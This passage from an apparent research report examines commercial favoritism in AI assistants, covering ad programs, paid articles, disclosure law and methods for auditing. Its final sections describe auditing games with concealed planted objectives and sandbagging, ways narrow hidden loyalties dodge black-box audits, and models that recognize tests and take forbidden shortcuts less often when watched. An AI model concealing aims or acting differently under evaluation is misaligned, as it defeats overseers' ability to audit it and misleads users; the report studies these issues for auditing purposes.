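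This is good evidence that text frequency affects which products a model identifies as popular, but only indirect evidence about recommendations, which the study didn't test. Parikh's survey gives a reason for caution, since the brand a model names first is often not the one it recommends. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* lists text frequency, web search and tuning as the three influences on which brands appear, but doesn't measure any of them.

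### Traits passed on through model-generated data

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a preference might pass from one to the next. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a version of this, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, a model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal (described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*).

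Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It occurred when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in about 50% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

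Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give reasons not to dismiss subliminal learning in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. By changing how they trained the student model, they produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it under the usual method. They also found that selected parts of a real preference dataset could make models more sycophantic, and that this effect carried over to different student models.

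There is therefore strong evidence that models can inherit traits from other models' text, but only weak evidence that brand favoritism spreads this way, because none of these experiments measured brand recommendations. The preference-tuning results from Blank and colleagues come from a realistic training process, so they are probably more relevant to commercial models than the number-sequence results.

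### Articles written to influence assistants

Companies can also pay vendors to publish articles that assistants will find. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated one such operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, identified the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. This led them to 3,755 accounts on three platforms. In the 1,985 accounts they analyzed, they counted 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Many ranked the products in a category and put the client first.

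The researchers then asked nine assistants the kinds of questions these articles were written to answer. Accounts in the network were the source of 4.5% of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that named a client raised the share to 20%, but some of those pages were probably genuine coverage. Eight of the assistants named the clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories.

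The 52% figure doesn't show how much the articles helped, because the study had no comparison group of similar companies that bought no articles. The clients had run long campaigns, and assistants might have named some of them anyway. Tang and colleagues describe better evidence of an effect, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast that showed a vendor getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days.

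That speed suggests live search, because an assistant can cite a new page without any retraining. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a related pattern in 34,960 answers collected by the vendor Aiso. GPT mentioned a client in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the model's visible searches and sources. The rate was 49% when the answer cited the client's website and the model had not searched for the brand by name. This is only a correlation, and a model that was already going to recommend a brand might look for its website.

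Preferences from training can also influence what an assistant searches for. In a study by the vendor geoSurge, covered in Search Engine Land's *AI models favor familiar brands in search*, models searched for 55.7% of the brands they recalled most readily and 17.4% of other brands. The study didn't show that familiarity caused the searches, but it fits Monaco and colleagues' finding that popular brands were more likely to appear in GPT-5.5's first search.

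There is strong evidence that vendors' articles reach assistants through search, but no comparable evidence that they have changed brand preferences through training. This could happen, however. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how text that outsiders post on websites can end up in pretraining data, and Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that a small amount of planted data can install a behavior in a language model.

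### Whether a company could buy a preference

A developer could almost certainly tune a model to favor a paying partner. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to promote a fictitious company.

Changing the labels in ordinary tuning data can also change how much a model favors a brand. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this at Microsoft to reduce favoritism (*A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, 2026). They had tuned a small model on 700,000 examples to judge how well an advertisement matched a search. When they put different retailers' names on the same 2,000 advertisements, one large retailer scored about 1.5 points above the average of five others.

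Wang and colleagues randomly removed half of that retailer's examples, and most of the lead remained. When they instead removed half of the examples that rated the retailer's advertisements as good or fair, the lead disappeared. The differences are small, each version was trained only once, and the model judged advertisements rather than recommending products. Still, the result suggests whoever controls the labels can raise or lower a company's standing without writing any promotional text.

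A software company could pay a developer to add its manuals and code examples to the tuning data to improve the assistant's technical support. The model might then recommend that company's software more often, even if the deal never mentioned preference and neither side intended it. Parikh's results don't show how many examples this would take, because the data contained too few brand recommendations to test.

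This research contains no documented public case of a company paying a developer to tune a model toward its brand. That is only weak evidence that no such deal exists, because the studies examined models and data rather than contracts, and most developers keep their tuning data private. Buying an advertisement next to an answer is a separate kind of deal and need not change the model.

Checking whether models from different developers share a preference can help identify its cause. Models from many developers pick Brooks, so a deal with one developer is unlikely to explain the preference, unless the others trained on answers from that developer's model or used the model as a judge. An auditor would have more reason to ask about contracts if only one developer's models favored a brand and the preference first appeared in a particular version.

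## What companies and the law say about paid placement

No major AI company openly sells recommendations inside its assistant's answers, but several sell ads next to them. Qiu and Mei reviewed companies' public documentation in May 2026 and found no working product with a disclosed auction for placing sponsored content in the generated text. Such a review can't rule out private contracts. Auditors can still use the published statements, because a promise that ads don't influence answers is specific enough to test.

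### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to some US users on February 9, 2026, under the rules in its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Ads can appear to logged-in adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans, but not to subscribers on more expensive plans or to business and education customers. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. OpenAI places each ad below the answer, labels it as sponsored, and shows no ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18.

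By October 21, ChatGPT's ad program covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. How often users see an ad depends on what they ask. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, found ads on about 26% of more than 50,000 commercial prompts. Rijo's *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (2026) reports that another vendor, Adthena, found ads on only 4.47% of US queries. Adthena's figure is probably lower because fewer of its queries were about buying something.

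OpenAI originally matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Advertisers now submit bids as well. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, OpenAI recommends starting bids of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also describe the conversations in which they want to appear, though this doesn't guarantee placement. Qiu and Mei describe the sale as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. A more relevant ad can therefore beat one with a higher bid, and the winner pays roughly the minimum it needed to win.

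Advertisers can also target specific people. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes a test by the news site 404 Media, which bought ads and found that it could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. OpenAI replied that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target the people on it. An auditor who uses newly created accounts would probably never see these ads.

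EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes how OpenAI says its ad system works. One language model selects candidate ads based on the conversation, an auction sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. OpenAI runs these steps on services, models and code that are separate from the system that writes the answer. The conversation informs the choice of ads, but OpenAI promises that the ads do not influence the answer.

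The nominating model could itself favor certain brands. Wang and colleagues found that a model's ad-relevance scores changed slightly when only the retailer's name changed, so a company might lose ad placements as well as recommendations because of its name.

### Testing whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." An OpenAI executive told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

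The most detailed outside audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, examines where the ads appear and who sees them. Emma Lurie and colleagues published it in August 2026, after creating 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and races. They held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from the answers.

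Accounts with lower assigned incomes were more likely to see ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds by 2%, so a difference of about $34,000 would halve them. The researchers could not tell whether this came from OpenAI's system, the advertisers' choices or the simulated conversations.

Displaying ads separately from an answer doesn't establish that the answer is independent of the advertiser. SE Ranking came closer to testing this by checking whether answers cited the advertiser as a source. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT's answers did so in 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers would have cited the same companies without the ads. Some companies may buy ads because the answers leave them out. Citation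 rates also exclude answers that recommend a brand without citing its website.

Auditors could run a much stronger test now that companies can buy ads through the self-serve system OpenAI introduced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). A few cooperating companies would switch their campaigns on and off in randomly chosen weeks or regions. The auditor would ask the same questions throughout and compare how often the answers recommended those companies. The auditor could then estimate both terms in Qiu and Mei's formula, the probability of a recommendation with and without the commercial intervention, which outsiders can rarely do. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is already exploring regional experiments with measurement companies, but to measure whether ads increase sales.

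Among more than a billion users, a rise in a brand's mention rate from 30% to 31% could move a lot of money. To detect that rise, an auditor would need about 33,000 independent answers with the campaign on and as many with it off. Even a precise result would apply only to the campaigns tested, and would miss favors that OpenAI granted only to its largest or oldest advertisers.

A cheaper test compares two Free accounts, one with ads turned off. Because both accounts are on the same plan, the auditor is less likely to be comparing different models. But if the model had learned in training to favor advertisers, both accounts would get the same biased answers, and the comparison would not reveal the bias.

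Auditors should also ask follow-up questions after an ad appears, because the model that writes ChatGPT's answers might read the ads displayed below them. In the drug-advertising experiment, many models became more likely to choose a drug when its advertisement was in the prompt.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has tuned its answers to favor a product, because they can't see the training data or the tuning process. Outsiders can still detect favoritism if it is large, but they can't establish its cause. To learn whether advertising caused it, an investigator would need to know whether ad clicks or revenue influence how OpenAI trains or selects the models that answer users, and whether any advertiser has a side agreement.

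Users' suspicions are weak evidence of paid placement. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes widespread speculation, before OpenAI began its ad test, that ChatGPT's answers contained paid placements.

### Promises that change

An audit needs a dated copy of each policy because companies revise them. In February, OpenAI kept ads away from health topics. By August, it allowed some health and finance ads. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counts four changes to the rules since March. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, SE Ranking reports finding ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts.

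When ads launched in ChatGPT, they did not appear after it generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a visual ad format that would appear during image generation.

Neither change breaks the promise about answers. Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* is more relevant, because it found OpenAI job listings that mention "native" and "conversational" formats. Native ads imitate the content around them, so they would be harder to tell from the answer. But the listings don't show that OpenAI will release these formats, and it could label such ads clearly if it does.

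### What other companies promise

Most of the positions in this table come from Qiu and Mei's review of official pages in May 2026.

| Stated position | What an outsider could test | What would need internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no ads beside Claude's answers, no advertiser influence, no unsolicited third-party product placements | Whether ads appear, and whether Claude favors brands that other models don't | Contracts with the companies it favors |
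| Google: ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews | Whether every ad has a clear label | Whether ad data affects the text of the overview |
| Microsoft: ads below Copilot's answers, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation | Whether answers change when a campaign starts or stops | Whether the answering model reads the ads |
| Perplexity: advertisers can't pay to appear among related products | Whether a shop rises in the listings after it joins Perplexity's checkout program | The ranking code and any fees |
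| Meta: conversations with its AI may personalize ads on its other services | Whether a test account's ads change after a conversation | Whether anyone pays for a place in the answers |

According to Maier and colleagues, Google began putting ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and had added eleven countries by December. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, as Goldman reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). By spring, Google was not ruling them out, according to Search Engine Land.

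Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, increasingly shows ads, according to Schneier on Security. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of an ad product inside xAI's Grok. This gives less assurance than a promise not to sell ads, since xAI could start selling them without breaking a commitment.

Anthropic makes the strongest commitment on advertising, but it covers only third-party products. Anthropic could keep that commitment while its models favored Claude, as they did in Parikh's survey. In the positions that Qiu and Mei collected, no company promises to treat its own products like its competitors'.

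### Checkout and licensing deals

An operator can profit from a recommendation without selling an ad. Qiu and Mei list shopping or checkout programs from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta. An operator that earns a commission on purchases made through its assistant has a reason to favor the shops that take part.

When OpenAI announced Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each completed purchase but that ChatGPT would not favor their products in its results. It described those results as unsponsored and ranked by relevance. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI said, ChatGPT would consider whether each one offered Instant Checkout and was the primary seller, along with price, availability and quality. By OpenAI's own account, then, a commercial arrangement could influence which merchant made the sale, even if it did not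 influence which product the user bought.

Auditors could test this by following shops that join or leave such a program. They would record each shop's position for the same product before and after the change, and compare any shift with that of shops whose status stayed the same. A higher position after joining would not necessarily be unfair, because a quick checkout is convenient for the buyer. Auditors would need OpenAI's ranking rules to find out how much weight the company gave to convenience and to the fee.

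Content licensing could influence recommendations less directly. OpenAI's SearchGPT often cited Tom's Guide and Runner's World in Sielinski's sample of answers about running gear, and their publishers, Future and Hearst, both signed licensing agreements with OpenAI in 2024. The agreements may not explain the citations, since both sites publish many reviews of running gear. Publishers without an agreement may also block OpenAI's crawler, which leaves ChatGPT fewer of their pages to cite.

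If licensing increased a publisher's citations, the brands its reviewers liked would benefit without paying anyone. An auditor could compare the publisher's citation rate before and after the agreement, using assistants from companies with no such agreement as controls. The auditor would need to see the contract to learn whether the publisher had bargained for prominence.

### Ads beside an answer and influence inside it

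Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four levels: naming a product, framing a subject in a way that favors a product or category, steering what the user does next, and shaping the user's preferences over time. Although an operator can label a paid product mention, it can't easily label a caveat or question that the model left out. To detect influence through framing, an auditor needs the answer that the model would have given without that influence.

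Researchers are already building systems that put ads inside answers. In an example from *AdSteer* (2026), a user asks about herbal supplements for bloating, and the system includes a sponsored product, Enzymedica BeanAssist, in its list of recommendations. A competing method adds the product in a promotional sentence after the advice. *AdSteer* treats the smoother placement within the list as an improvement, but a reader would find it harder to recognize as an ad.

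*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would be easier to audit. The model first writes a complete answer without seeing any ads. An auction then assigns prewritten ads to gaps in the text, leaving the original sentences and their order unchanged. If the operator saved the original answer, an investigator could delete the ads from the final version and check that the remaining text matched.

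Even disclosed paid placement in chatbot answers might be unpopular. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, only 4.2% found ads in the answers acceptable, though the sample was small and few people had seen such ads by then.

### Ads that reach agents through their tools

An assistant can pass on ads even if its operator sells none. AI agents look up products and prices by calling outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. The company that runs a tool can include paid items in its results, and the user may learn about the payment only if the model mentions it.

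Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for such ads in November 2026. They read the descriptions of 101,363 tool servers that answered without a login and sent test queries to tools that only look things up. They found evidence of ads on 579 servers (0.57%), and 226 of these returned ads in their results. Of 122,656 packages that users can install on their own computers, 52 served ads.

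Those are minimum figures. Almost 160,000 servers required credentials, so the researchers could not examine them, and they got usable results from fewer than half of the tools they considered safe to test. They also counted servers without measuring how often people used each one, so one popular shopping tool could deliver more ads than hundreds of obscure ones.

Most of the ads the researchers traced to a tool's operator were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys something. An operator can add such a link to a result the tool would have returned anyway, so the link alone is not evidence of favoritism. Sponsored items, which can change which results the agent receives and their order, came from only nine servers.

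The ads depended on what the user seemed to want. When the researchers repeated a query, the two sets of ads had a Jaccard similarity of 0.94. When they kept the topic but changed the purpose, for example from general interest to buying, the similarity fell by 0.40. Labeling did not improve for queries about buying. Of 6,499 ads, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label and 30.0% named the advertiser. An agent could not tell where 64.9% of the links led without opening them. EasyList, a standard list for blocking web ads, matched only 4.5% of the links.

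The study followed these labels only as far as the tool's response, so it doesn't show how many reached users. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, models often didn't mention the sponsorship, although in that case the operator had asked them to favor the sponsor. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach standard fields to each paid item, including the advertiser and the reason for its selection. The app could then display a label regardless of what the model wrote. An auditor could check whether the label reached the user by comparing the tool's output with the user's screen.

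Companies' promises about ads don't clearly cover paid results that a model repeats from a shopping tool. If Claude repeated one, Anthropic would have received no money, but the user might still get an undisclosed ad.

### US law on deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including those that involve chatbots. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. Xu and colleagues quote the FTC's 2015 policy, which treats an ad as deceptive if consumers mistake it for independent or impartial content.

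The closest precedent is the FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told visitors that its rankings were objective, but the FTC alleged that it sold positions in them to companies. LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle. An operator that promised independent answers and secretly sold places in them would risk a similar case. An auditor could supply evidence that recommendations rose when a campaign began, but the FTC would probably need contracts or payment records to prove a sale.

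OpenAI has also promised that ChatGPT's answers will remain "independent and unbiased". An audit that found favoritism but no payment could contradict the literal wording of that promise. OpenAI could reply that "unbiased" means only that advertisers have no influence, because the promise appears in a post about advertising. A preference that followed companies' ad spending would therefore be much stronger evidence of deception than a strong preference for Brooks, which would be weak evidence.

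### EU and UK rules on ranking and self-preference

Since 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned companies from providing search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments for higher ranking. Its definition of ranking doesn't depend on the technology, so the ban plausibly covers a chatbot that searches the web and lists insurers. An answer the model writes from training alone fits the term "search results" less well, but a more general ban on hiding the commercial purpose of a message could still apply if someone had paid for the recommendation.

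Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users when something is an ad, whose ad it is and why they are seeing it. This is a useful standard for an audit, and Pouryousef and colleagues used it to choose what to look for in tool results. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition well.

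The act also requires very large search engines to keep a public archive of their ads, which would help an auditor compare companies' recommendation rates before and after they advertised. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. But the duty applies only after the European Commission designates the service.

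The EU's Digital Markets Act bans certain large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products more favorably than competitors' similar products. The ban applies regardless of payment or intent. It covers Google Search, plausibly including the AI answers on its results pages. The act can also cover virtual assistants, but the European Commission designated no chatbots in 2023 or 2024, and OpenAI was not among the gatekeepers.

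The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business a special regulatory status in October 2025. The decision covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly and to give businesses an effective way to complain. Under such a rule, a shop could object to its treatment without having to show that a competitor had paid for placement.

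### Favoritism that nobody paid for

Most disclosure rules apply only when someone has paid, and many kinds of favoritism don't involve a payment to the operator.

| Source of the favoritism | Who pays whom | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation sold by the operator | The brand pays the operator | Disclosure and deception rules |
| Paid item in a tool's results | The brand pays the tool's operator | Disclosure rules, though the model may drop the label |
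| Promotional article that the assistant finds | The brand pays a vendor or publisher | Rules on disguised advertising, which mainly affect the brand and publisher |
| The developer's own product | Nobody | Self-preferencing rules for a few large companies |
| Preference learned in training | Nobody | Usually none, unless the company's own claims are misleading |

The articles that Tang and colleagues traced in China show how someone can pay for placement without going through the company that runs the assistant. That company may not know that someone paid for a page its assistant cites, so it has nothing to disclose. Tang and colleagues excluded genuine news outlets from their analysis and made no general claim that the accounts or their clients had broken the law.

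A learned preference is even harder to regulate through disclosure. If preference tuning led a model to favor Brooks over Nike, there would be no sponsor to name. The developer may not know that the preference exists, or may know but be unable to explain it.

There are good reasons not to treat such a preference as advertising. A magazine editor who likes Brooks doesn't have to label every favorable review. An assistant also has to favor some options over others to give useful advice, and a warning that its answers may reflect learned preferences would apply to almost every answer. Labels did little to protect readers even in the e-book experiment, where the steering was deliberate.

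But a popular model can repeat the same preference to millions of people, while an editor's taste affects one magazine. Favoritism can also hurt a competitor's sales even if nobody paid for it. One possible compromise would be to require operators of the largest assistants to measure and publish how often those assistants recommend each company in important markets, such as insurance or cloud services. Regulators could then question an unexplained lead without first proving a payment. However, companies would have a precise target for their marketing, and operators might adjust their assistants to match market shares even where that made the advice worse.

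## Whether auditors can find a preference planted on purpose

When an audit of a commercial assistant finds no planted preference, outsiders can't tell whether the assistant has none or the audit was too weak to find one. A blind auditing game avoids this problem because the organizers know what is hidden. A red team trains a model to pursue a hidden aim, a blue team investigates the model without knowing the aim, and the organizers compare the blue team's conclusion with the actual aim. The researchers also knew the incentive in the flight and e-book experiments, but they were testing models and readers, not auditors.

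The organizers can also give teams different levels of access. One team might only chat with the model, while another searches its training data or examines its internals (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

### The first game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the founding experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even when those programs reward bad answers. For example, it would add chocolate to a recipe that didn't need any, because it had been trained on documents stating that reward models score such recipes higher. They also trained the model to conceal this aim. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim.

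The three successful teams could search the training data and examine the model's internals, while the fourth could only send prompts and read answers. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, could reveal the model's aim, but asking the model about it didn't work. The training data also contained clues, since it included the documents about what reward models score highly.

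Deeper access probably explains the difference in results, but four teams are a small sample. The same three teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

### When some of the models are innocent

That game had no innocent models, so no team could lose by accusing one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners included innocent models in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The rest were innocent, but the red team could give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

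The blue team had 160 person-hours to question the five models, read transcripts and examine internals. It classified only one model correctly. It flagged all three models that had no planted quirk and missed one of the two that had one. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the game shows how easily auditors can mistake a harmless quirk for a planted one.

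False alarms would be a bigger problem with brands, because every assistant has brand preferences that nobody planted. In the ChoiceEval audit, models from three developers all favored Tesla, Samsung and Marriott. An auditor searching for one planted preference would find many ordinary ones first. A realistic auditing game about brands would therefore need some models with strong learned preferences but no planted one, and the blue team would have to distinguish them from models with a planted preference.

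### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench replaces the human blue team with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models, with four models per behavior, and trained the models not to disclose the behavior. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

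The investigator always had ordinary chat, including the ability to write a system prompt. In most tests it also had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the investigator's tool supplies | 51.6% |
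| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator used them badly. For example, it never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

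Sheshadri and colleagues call those three tools black-box because they don't examine the model's internals, but the tools allow more than most users of a commercial assistant can do. A person typing into ChatGPT can't remove the chat format or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. The 35.5% for chat alone comes from conditions closer to an ordinary user's, though the investigator could still edit the system prompt.

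In AuditBench, tools that examined internals helped with some models, but none beat the best black-box tools overall. This is compatible with the result of the first game, because the human teams could also search the training data, which AuditBench didn't offer, and people may interpret the tools' output better than a small model does. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming-competition formats, which pointed toward the hidden behavior of faking solutions to pass tests. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behavior.

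The training method mattered as much as the tool. When researchers planted the behavior through documents describing it and used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. When they planted it through example conversations and used the stronger method, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a commercial assistant wouldn't know which methods had been used.

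These rates also overstate the investigator's ability. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and the investigator succeeded even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. An auditor who named ten companies as secret sponsors and was right about one would have falsely accused the other nine. However, a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 could well find more.

### The planted behaviors closest to brand favoritism

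None of AuditBench's 14 behaviors involves promoting another company's product. The closest is subtle self-promotion, for instance when the model summarizes information. The investigator identified this reliably through chat alone, because the self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers. This result is encouraging for audits of affiliation bias, at least when a model promotes itself to everyone.

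Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it could have the model write users' messages in batches, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, a trace of the conversations it was trained on. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

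The contrast between these two models is probably the most useful result for brand audits. Auditors should have a good chance of catching an assistant that recommends one insurer to everybody, but they could easily miss one that favors an insurer only with a certain kind of customer, unless they test that kind of customer. Some models already did this in the flight experiment, where how often they recommended a sponsor depended on how wealthy the customer seemed.

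### Listing the beneficiaries but not the circumstances

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits detected a narrow planted loyalty only when the auditors knew whom it served, and even then the detection rate was low.

The hardest step in a general search for hidden aims is often thinking of the right hypothesis. Brand auditors have an advantage because they already know the hypothesis will be that the assistant favors a particular company. Most markets have a limited number of plausible beneficiaries, so the auditor can list them, starting with the developer's partners, investors and advertisers, and run a brand swap for each.

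The circumstances are much harder to list. Forty product categories, nine kinds of buyer, twenty countries and ten languages make 72,000 combinations, and a preference might depend on something else, such as the buyer's current supplier.

Averaging over many questions can miss a preference that appears only in rare circumstances. Suppose an assistant normally recommends an insurer in 30% of answers, but in 90% when a particular circumstance arises, which happens in one question out of 100. Its overall rate rises only to 30.6%. An auditor comparing the assistant with an earlier version that lacks the preference would need about 92,000 independent answers from each version to detect that rise. An auditor who knew the circumstance and tested only that would need about a dozen from each. If the circumstance arises in one question out of 10,000, an audit with 500 different prompts has a 95% chance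 of never encountering it.

A sponsor wants sales, so a paid preference that almost never appears is usually worth little, and one that affects many purchases should appear in an audit of common questions. This argument works well for products like running shoes, but it works badly for large contracts. A software company could profit from a preference that appeared only when hospitals were choosing a records system, even though very few conversations would trigger it.

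AuditBench's best tools suggest a practical way to search more widely. An auditor could have a language model write thousands of different buying situations, run a brand swap in each, look for groups of situations where one company does unusually well, and retest those groups on new prompts.

Access to the training data would help more with brands than with most hidden aims, because a company's name is easy to search for. A large set of examples recommending one insurer to new parents would be strong evidence of a planted preference. But finding no such examples wouldn't rule out favoritism, since OLMo 3's brand choices shifted during preference tuning on data that contained almost none. Outsiders rarely see a commercial developer's training data, though a regulator or an auditor under contract might.

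### When a model suspects a test

An audit can also fail if the model recognizes it and behaves differently. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A developer could in principle train an assistant to show no favoritism whenever a question looked like an audit. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns more generally that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests might appear harmless in testing and act differently in use.

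Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean the model concluded that it was, and a safety test may look much stranger than a question about shoes. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when they are in a test.

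Auditors can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may recognize a test without saying so, so counts of stated suspicion are minimum figures. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using a model's internals could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models studied.

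It is less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internals showed a link between awareness of a test and a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company said little about the size or direction of the effect.

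Two other results seem to conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed. The test was quick, and peralice calls the findings tentative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference unless the agents were also told what it measured. The effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong.

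The two results came from different models, but the wording may also explain part of the difference, because peralice's line mentioned behavior, which hinted at the purpose. If so, auditors have more reason to hide what they are measuring than the fact that they are measuring.

A model that treats a prompt as a test doesn't always look better, either. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. An assistant that treated a question as a test of brand bias might list more small companies than usual, while one that treated it as a quiz might name the market leader. Either could happen without a planted preference and would give the auditor the wrong recommendation rate. None of these studies measured brand recommendations, so the size of the error in a brand audit is unknown.

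### Making audit prompts look ordinary

The prompts least likely to look like a test are ones that real buyers wrote, with their spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and half-explained needs. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists multiple-choice options and sterile, formal wording among the cues that reveal a test. The matched ratings and review counts in the skincare test would be another cue. A brand swap needs some of that matching, but full product pages make it less obvious.

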